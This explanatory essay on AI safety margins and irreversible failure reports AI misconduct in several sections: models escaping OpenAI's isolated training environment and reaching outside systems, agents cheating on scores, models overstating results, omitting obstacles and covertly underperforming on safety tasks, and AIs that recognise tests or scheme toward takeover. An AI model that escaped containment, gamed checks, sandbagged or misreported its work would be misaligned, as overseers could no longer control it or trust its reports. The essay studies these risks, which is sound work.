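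Another approach is to change the rules about belief that the argument relies on. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves, and offers two that remain consistent. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, which replace certainty with probability. They describe the solutions so far as partial.

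An AI could also pass its gatekeeper on to its successor unchanged. It would then need to show only that the successor could not alter or bypass the gatekeeper, without having to vouch for all the successor's reasoning. This protects only against what the gatekeeper's specification covers.

Löb's theorem probably poses less practical danger than the gap between a model and the world. Mathematicians cannot prove ordinary arithmetic consistent from within arithmetic, but they trust it because generations of use have produced no contradiction. An AI could have similar grounds for trusting its successor's logic. But even if that logic were flawless, the AI could have given its successor the wrong goal or a mistaken picture of the world.

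### What the impossibility proofs rule out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use Turing's halting problem to argue that no proof of safety for a superintelligence is possible. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if T stops. The checker could therefore determine whether each program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker exists.

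The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must handle every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in an essay on predicting AI that the same reasoning shows no general method can tell whether a program behaves like a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators because they choose designs they can understand. The midpoint program is also easy to verify, even though programmers write it in languages that can express any computation.

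Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, but think a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be restricted that way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think the builders of a highly capable AI would have to show that it can't run arbitrary computations, and they call this an important unsolved challenge.

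A gatekeeper that limits an AI's actions weakens this worry, because the proof can cover the gatekeeper instead of the AI. Suppose an AI that can compute anything controls a dam only through a valve that cannot physically open more than halfway. Engineers can calculate the greatest possible flow through the valve without knowing anything about the AI's reasoning. They would still have to make sure that the AI had no other way to act, such as persuading an operator to open a second valve.

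Part of the difficulty also comes from how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Their control has to stop the AI whenever harm is predictable and let it act otherwise. Without the second requirement, containment becomes possible, because a gatekeeper can block every plan submitted without a valid proof of safety. It will block some harmless plans, but it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

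Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very simple machines that run for as long as possible before stopping. When they wrote, the longest-running machine known to stop with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer. The proof covers every machine of that size, even though no general method exists for this problem. But finding it took decades, and the machines were far simpler than any useful AI.

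Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. This rules out predicting each decision, but safety does not require that. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of chess programs could not foresee the moves but could predict that the program would try to win. He concludes that AI can be made safer but never 100 percent safe.

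Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no simple method can predict whether an AI will act safely, because the AI could use the method too. It could then learn the outcome of its own deliberation before deliberating, which they think no intelligent system can do. But limits on an agent's available actions can settle some outcomes in advance, whatever the agent decides. A prisoner in a locked cell can spend all night deciding what to do and still know that breakfast will be in the cell. Their argument has more force if an AI's safety depends on its good judgement instead of such limits.

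## Do more capable AI systems find failures sooner, including their own?

An AI whose safety rests on its own judgement would have to notice its mistakes before they did harm. As of late 2026, the best AI systems can find flaws in other people's work that experts missed for years, but they have been much less successful at finding their own weaknesses.

### Flaws in other people's work

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. An international team designed it to stay secure against quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards, and experts reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's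 AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a serious weakness in about 60 hours of work, which cost roughly $100,000.

HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Some grids have symmetries. A square grid, for example, lands exactly on itself when turned 90 degrees about one of its points. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding the right kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would speed up an attack, but nobody knew whether this could be done. Mythos found such a symmetry, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had thought.

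The weakness was a known unknown, like Wheeler's fission-product poison at Hanford. Researchers had already described what an attacker would need but did not know whether it existed. Mythos answered that question much faster than people had, which is valuable, but doing so did not require identifying a new kind of danger.

Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and succeeded. The person in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave project management advice.

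Mythos also improved an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, weakened from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its type, but still far too slow to run. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, a cryptographer considers the two results very different in quality. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key. Because the AES attack can't be checked this way, two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident in an idea that the model had reached in a week. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography.

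Software is a better test of whether a more capable model finds more flaws, because many organisations have searched similar code with different tools. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and gave selected organisations access to secure their own software. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates the ability to find a flaw from the ability to exploit a known one.

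Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks on exploiting flaws into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. But they were searching much harder, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models. A startup reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, but the model found no new classes of vulnerability.

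The most informative case may be curl, a code library for moving data over the internet and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than the earlier tools. Curl may have few flaws left, or it may still have some that tools of this kind all miss. Either would produce a nearly clean scan, so the result doesn't show which is right.

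Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. A model that can build a working attack can use it to check whether a suspected weakness is real.

Hacking ability kept rising through the year. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and the institute reported that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’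 British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute as calling the results a floor on the models' abilities, because the models had done original security research of a kind the institute had not seen before.

This is discouraging if people have to set margins around an AI. The institute's staff measure such systems professionally, and their estimate of how strong a network had to be to last the year was wrong the first time they used it.

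### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A system can be far better than people at a task and still have undiscovered weaknesses. The clearest example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than any human player, learned mainly by playing against itself. The rules of Go are simple and completely known, so its practice games simulated real games perfectly. Under these conditions, an AI should be able to find its failures before they matter.

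In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program just to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It placed a small group of stones, let KataGo surround them, and then surrounded KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without direct help from a computer.

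KataGo had not learned about the weakness from self-play, probably because its opponent shared it. Neither side had learned that a ring was vulnerable, so neither tried to attack one, and millions more such games would have helped little.

KataGo's developers then added positions like these to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this one, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were versions of the ring. Engineers did not remove the weakness even though they had identified it and had a perfect simulator and a clear definition of losing.

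A much weaker program found the flaw once somebody trained it to look, which gives some hope that developers could test any AI this way before relying on it. But the search worked because a game of Go always ends with a winner. An attacker program trained against an AI that designs drugs would need some way to check, thousands of times over, whether it had just caused a failure.

### Predicting success and reporting failure

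A system that knew how likely it was to succeed at each task could decline those it would probably get wrong, even without a complete list of its weaknesses. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models before and during various tasks to predict whether they would succeed. Every model was overconfident. Most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On long tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

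The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so the bad decisions came from the estimates. Suppose a job earns $1 if it succeeds and costs $1 if it fails. An AI that estimates a 70 percent chance of success will take the job, expecting to gain 40 cents. If the true chance is 40 percent, it loses 20 cents on average. When the researchers showed the models their past failures, some became less overconfident and made much better choices, but others did not. More capable models now exist, but the study gives little reason to expect that size alone fixed the problem.

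AI systems can also underestimate their own abilities. When Anthropic first asked Mythos to attack AES, the model kept concluding that it could not improve on existing work because so many people had studied the cipher. A researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to look for something new, and it found the main idea for the attack three days after the last message. A developer who had based a safety margin on the model's own estimate of its abilities would have made the margin too small.

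Some errors are random slips that a second attempt would avoid, and others are systematic mistakes that every attempt repeats. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) calls the random share of a model's error "incoherence" and measures it in a range of tasks.

The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of size varied, but larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several experiments. Larger models can still be more reliable, because incoherence is the share of error that is random. If systematic error falls from 8 units to 2 and random error falls from 4 to 3, the random share rises from 33 to 60 percent even though total error falls from 12 to 5.

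This is partly good news for safety margins, because repeated attempts can catch random errors. There is also evidence that different models increasingly make the same mistakes. The two findings are compatible, because the first is about how a single model varies between attempts and the second is about which wrong answers separate models share on exam questions. An AI could become more erratic on long tasks and still share blind spots with other AIs.

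Even a system that knows it has failed may not report it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

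OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes a similar problem. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In such cases the AI has noticed the failure, but the people who would have to act on it do not know about it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results on such tests harder to interpret.

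### Safety research with a score to improve

AI systems can also look for ways to make other AI systems safer, and on some problems they already do this better than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures in small open models. The failures included telling users what they want to hear, stating things the model has correctly identified as false, and following instructions hidden in a document.

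For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and used the resulting score to choose what to try next. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

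Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on the hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then collected 30 ideas for addressing seven of the failures from 28 people with safety research experience. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the humans.

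Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest between humans and agents. The humans had up to eight hours and never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not revise them. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. The agents' advantage seems to come largely from their ability to try, fail and adjust at a cost of about $4 an hour.

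The methods also had side effects that the safeguards did not catch. After training, the models did worse at following precise instructions in all ten runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability passed these methods because, with only 200 test questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A more sensitive check would have taken more computing time. The researchers measured only three general abilities, so harm to any other would not have appeared in the results.

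Some agents cheated. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is the nearest thing so far to an AI making its own successor safe, and it went well. But the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index, and the audit looked only for failures the researchers had already chosen.

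Wen and Kirchner had also worked with Qiu and others on an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. It asked agents how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, which is a small version of people supervising a superintelligence. The agents also outperformed human researchers on this problem.

All of these successes depended on a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have no score to improve if a failure were too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. They also worry about failures that appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. In two days, five agents can run 480 tests if each test takes half an hour, but only five if each takes two days. Progress on slow, rare failures could therefore fall behind progress on general ability, where feedback comes quickly.

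### Safety research without a score

Nobody can look up which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgments about this with pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then rated the proposals again. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters were confident and the scores were far apart. On these, another researcher's ratings favor the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time.

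The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same winner as the researchers 60 percent of the time. Someone flipping a coin would do that well about 4 times in 100, so with several models in the test, even this result is weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the strongest models on other tasks. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

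A low score on TASTE does not prove poor judgement. The benchmark has so few pairs that each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way. It also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong on questions this uncertain. A commenter on the *TASTE* discussion thread said that the human raters seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the AI had used little computation and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one addressed it.

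By contrast, AI models can do well on research that provides feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem in building better AI systems and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much to run.

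*IdeaTaste* (2026), by contrast, had six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose broadly the right directions but fell far short on specific approaches. This test has the same weakness as TASTE, since it would count a brilliant proposal as a miss if no human had thought of it.

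Difficulty does not explain the difference between these results. Breaking HAWK was harder than choosing between two short proposals, at least for people. But a wrong attack on HAWK fails to recover the key, and a bad training method gets a low score, so the AI can drop it and try again. An AI gets no comparable signal when it misjudges which line of safety research matters or overlooks a hazard that nobody has named. The evidence so far suggests that more capable systems get much better at removing failures once someone can recognise them on sight. There is much less evidence on whether they get better at recognising new ones.

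AI companies may use automated research to decide whether the next system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Research outputs rest on shared assumptions, and the agents producing them share training data and often the same weights. A hundred studies could therefore agree and all be misleading for the same reason, even if each reported its own evidence correctly. Human researchers share biases too, but they usually produce little enough work for other people to read.

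*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. According to its summary, each run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled changes, and researchers who looked through them often formed mistaken impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict which runs would go wrong. The scores often failed to capture what mattered about the safety question they stood for.

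### Testing containment with the strongest models

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment through a software flaw and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then limited how models in training could reach the internet but kept a few connections for purposes such as logging. In late September it discovered that an AI agent system in training had still got online and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

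The company's safety margin was an isolated environment, and a model breached it. The company had already seen one such failure in July, and the steps it took afterwards did not prevent another by a different route. Go programs retrained against known attacks were also vulnerable to new ones.

As part of the remedy, OpenAI assigned AI agents to attack its own training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models some internet access. The company fixed these weaknesses and cut off all live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that teams of the company's strongest models now continuously try to escape the environment, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI also monitors the models and does not rely on any single layer of protection.

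Present AI systems are well suited to such a search because there is a clear test of success, which is whether an agent has reached the internet. The search can therefore find many holes that human engineers would miss, but it covers only the kinds of escape that OpenAI has asked its agents to attempt. The company also tests with the strongest models it already has, while the environment has to contain the next model, which training is meant to make stronger. After Zero Energy, it would be unwise to assume that a network that contains one generation of models will contain the next.

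The result also depends on the testers doing their best. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model got less done on a coding task when researchers framed it as safety research rather than work on AI capabilities. OpenAI also found that monitors mostly missed such behaviour. If a team of agents reports that it found no way out, OpenAI needs reason to believe the agents looked properly and reported what they saw. Planting known holes for the agents to find would be only a partial check, as it is in ordinary testing.

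## What changes when a failure cannot be undone

After models got out of OpenAI's isolated environment in 2026, the company stopped training, repaired the environment and started again. Most engineering improves this way, because people can usually still build a better version after a failure. A failure that cannot be undone leaves no chance to correct the design, so the designer has to get the safety margin right beforehand.

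Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, wrote an essay about failures that cannot be undone, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He begins with spacecraft, because nobody can walk over to one and fix it.

### Two missions to Mars

By Yudkowsky's account, the Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected that something unforeseen would need fixing after launch, so they built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, controllers sent an update to stop the battery discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing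 but never regained contact.

The radio link could correct software faults that nobody had foreseen, as long as the fault did not affect the link.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which collected in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity and exploded when the propulsion system restarted. A vacuum chamber or a centrifuge on Earth could not have reproduced those months. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, had learned from earlier probes and spent years preparing, but still lost the spacecraft.

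A commenter on the essay objected that Viking belongs in a different category, because its fault came from a mistake on Earth that more care could have caught. A superintelligence would presumably not overwrite its own antenna software. It might also have predicted the leak in Mars Observer, since the behaviour of vapour in a pipe follows from known laws. The spacecraft therefore show how little room for error such projects leave human engineers. Whether a superintelligence would face the same difficulty depends on how well it understands what it is building.

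### Why a safe test differs from the dangerous case

Yudkowsky argues that "there just isn’t a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". In his view, people can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone if the experiment goes wrong, so all their evidence comes from those systems. He expects that at some point they, or an AI working for them, will rely on a system strong enough to kill everyone, and their theory of why it is safe will have to be right the first time.

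Yudkowsky compares testing an AI while it is still weak to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. An honest person and a patient thief will both return the ten dollars, because the thief can work out that it is not worth stealing. A misaligned AI that reasoned well would likewise know whether it was strong enough to act against people. Spacecraft engineers at least do not have to worry that a faulty valve will deliberately behave well during tests.

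The argument holds even if AI does not become dangerous overnight. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940. The French expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, leaving time to move troops there. The Germans got through too quickly for that, and although they advanced one unit at a time, the French could not redesign their defences between units.

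Another commenter described all three cases as failures of control, in which a system goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. Viking 1 lost its only channel for corrections, and Mars Observer had no sensor that detected the vapour. France misjudged how fast the attack would move and how fast it could respond. People overseeing an AI, like a person balancing a stick, have to notice a problem while they can still correct it. A highly capable AI could act faster than its overseers and might hide what it was doing.

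Some failures of a superintelligence would be recoverable. One commenter pointed out that people might survive the damage from an AI that cheats on its tasks or flails in unfamiliar situations, but might not get a second chance with one that schemes to take power. The strength of Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends partly on how likely an AI is to scheme if its makers fail to align it, that is, to make it pursue what they intend. Even without scheming, an accident with very powerful technology could be unrecoverable.

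An AI attempting a takeover could not rehearse it under real conditions either. When one reader pointed this out, another replied that a side only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent to win a contest. The second reader also doubted that one failed takeover would prevent later ones.

### When an AI changes itself or builds a successor

Suppose an AI retrains itself to plan better, but this slightly damages its ability to judge whether retraining has gone well. It may approve the change, and then use the same damaged judgement to approve others. The error would have disabled the mechanism for correcting errors, as happened with Viking's update.

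Some network equipment restores its old settings unless an administrator confirms the new ones within a few minutes. If the new settings accidentally lock the administrator out, he can't confirm them, so the equipment restores the old ones. An AI could keep its previous version and follow the same rule, but the confirmation has to come from something that the change can't affect. A badly altered AI might confirm the change itself, and it would have a reason to if retraining had given it new goals.

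An AI building a successor faces the same problem that Yudkowsky describes for humans, because it can safely test the successor only where the successor cannot do much harm. The AI might understand what it had built much better than people understand what they build. It would also have reason to be careful, since a successor with the wrong goals would threaten whatever the AI wanted. These advantages would protect people only if the AI itself wanted the right things.

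Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, accepts that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, the company thinks a well-aligned model might find new ways to keep its successors safe, or misalignment might compound from one generation to the next. If each generation halved the flaws it inherited, about a thousandth of them would remain after ten generations, whereas doubling them each time would produce about a thousand times as many.

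### How much weaker systems reveal

Before Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed the "first critical try" in response to his earlier arguments. This is the first attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempts. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky slid from claiming that people must get alignment right on that try to claiming that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. Carlsmith also stressed that people still learn from failures that don't destroy them.

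Yudkowsky rejects the stronger claim. He writes that NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, and that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without those lessons, but that the engineers had not learned enough. Some participants in the discussion of his essay therefore thought his critics had answered a position he did not hold.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, thinks each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that this probability depends to an important degree on preparation with weaker systems. Researchers can study alignment in those systems, use them to do safety research, and make the rest of society harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks accepts that some attempts will be critical, but he argues that Yudkowsky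 does not engage with the best reasons for thinking that preparation will work.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that the disagreement is over how much transfers from weaker systems to stronger ones. If a type of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it, although what they learn may not carry over. If it appears late, AIs without it may already have done a lot of useful work. Greenblatt thinks neither the essay nor its analogies can settle how large these effects are.

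The dispute is over what share of a stronger system's failures weaker systems reveal in time for someone to fix them. Suppose a new AI would have ten fatal flaws if nobody had studied its predecessors. Suppose also that each flaw has the same independent chance of showing up in those predecessors, and that developers fix every flaw that does. If that chance is 90 percent, developers fix all ten flaws only about 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they fix all ten about 90 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 99 percent of the time. Marks could therefore be right that preparation removes most of the danger, and Yudkowsky right that it would probably not be enough. The result also depends on the number of fatal flaws. If there was only one, a 90 percent chance of finding it would give a 90 percent chance of success.

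AI companies could start to estimate this share from their own records. For each new model, a company would list the serious failures it had found, then count how many had appeared in an earlier model and how many of the fixes developed on that model still worked. Before training began, researchers could write down the failures they expected, to avoid hindsight bias. If all 60 serious failures found in a new model had also appeared in its predecessors, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of such failures were new. This estimate would leave out any failures that nobody had discovered.

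The evidence is mixed on whether findings from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. The training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found for small models also worked on somewhat larger ones. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the simulated network Zero Energy, so testing it would not have revealed what GPT-6.2 Astra could do there.

A former aerospace engineer in the discussion estimated that, up to about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (cheap satellites made from standard parts) never made contact after launch or failed within days, compared with about 20 percent later. The engineer attributed most of the improvement to companies launching many copies of a carefully tested design, and to universities buying parts that had already flown. Lessons from earlier launches still applied because the new satellites were largely the same as the old ones. A participant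 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, noted that AI developers instead tend to test many changes separately, combine them in a new model, and then scale it up.

All these figures come from systems whose failures people survived. A share that stayed at 99 percent over many generations would be encouraging, particularly if the models had gained real power over that time. But it could fall sharply when an AI first had a realistic chance of taking control. Researchers could try to simulate such a chance in a convincing test, but an AI might recognise the test, and recent models are getting better at this.

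### Risk over successive steps

Even a small risk at each step becomes large if the steps continue. If every step carries an independent risk r of irretrievable failure, the chance of surviving n steps is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

The table shows what this means for a risk of 1 percent, and how low the risk would have to be for a 90 percent chance of surviving every step.

| Irreversible steps | Chance of survival at 1 percent risk per step | Highest risk per step for 90 percent survival |
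|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 95 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1 in 9,500 |

To keep the total risk the same over ten times as many steps, the risk at each step has to be about ten times smaller. The participant from the AI Futures Project thought people might have about a two-thirds chance of getting one critical try right, if their usual optimism about their own projects were the only other problem. At those odds, they would fail at least one of two independent tries 56 percent of the time. The participant expects several such tries, because each AI generation would build the next while human influence shrank.

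If the steps never end, as with a machine ecosystem that might drift into a lethal state, the risk at each step has to shrink fast enough to leave a lasting chance of survival. If the risk is 1 in 10 at the first step, 1 in 11 at the second, 1 in 12 at the third, and so on, the chance of surviving is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so after 81 steps the chance is 9/90, or 10 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risks are the squares of those fractions, 1 in 100, then 1 in 121, then 1 in 144, the chance of survival never falls below 90 percent. A commenter described the condition as a risk that shrinks faster than 1/n, but strictly, the risks at all the steps have to add up to a finite total.

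Marks expects the steps to end in a catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can deal with the rest. But another participant objected that the AIs would still have to build their own successors, and that making one AI that cares about people is much easier than making a long line of them. On this view, the handover only changes who has to keep the risk shrinking.

The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company's safety method is unsound and would fail at the first step, and otherwise it always works. The chance of surviving 100 steps is then 90 percent, compared with about 1 in 38,000 if each step carried an independent 10 percent risk. Surviving early steps would be good evidence that later steps are safe in the first case but not in the second. The real situation could be worse than the first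 case in one respect, because a method may work until the AI becomes capable enough to defeat it.

### Can a safety measure postpone failure until it is worse?

If failure is certain eventually, preventing an early one may be a mistake. The philosophy paper *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, illustrates this with a rock climber who is bound to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so if someone gives it to her, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

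Their argument against AI safety measures has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

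Together these premises imply that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and invite anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exclude everyday measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous.

The reasoning is correct in some forests. When foresters put out every small fire, dead wood can build up until a fire starts that nobody can control.

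Cappelen and colleagues defend the first premise against the objection that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch, which limits how reliable it can become. They also think that safety needs precision while harm does not, much as hitting a tiny bullseye is harder than throwing a dart at random. They think using AI to improve safety would not be enough either, because even if its powers to protect and to harm were equal on average, its power to harm would sometimes be greater.

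These replies support the claim that each step carries some minimum risk. By the formula above, a minimum risk makes failure certain only if the steps continue indefinitely. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of surviving ten steps is still 99.9 percent. So the first premise needs both a minimum risk and a civilisation that never stops taking risky steps.

The argument still holds without certainty. Suppose that without a safety measure, an accident kills 10,000 people and frightens everybody into stopping AI development for good. With the measure, the accident is prevented, but there is a 1 percent chance of an AI that kills all 8 billion people. The expected deaths are 10,000 without the measure and 80 million with it. But if people would carry on after the accident and face the same 1 percent risk, preventing the accident is clearly better. Which policy is better therefore depends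 almost entirely on which one leaves a lower chance of the final catastrophe, because a difference of more than 1 in 800,000 would outweigh the 10,000 early deaths.

The second premise assumes an answer to this question, because it makes the state of the whole world depend on how powerful AI is when it first fails. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that a larger early failure would teach people more, and answer that the same reasoning applies to each new climb in AI's power. That answer works if withholding a safety measure keeps AI's power low in every climb, but not if developers can make AI much more powerful without the measure. Some safety measures may contribute more to AI's power than others. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful as well as safer, so it probably attracts users and money. A better alarm for detecting escapes has less of this effect, though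 it may still make a company more willing to continue development.

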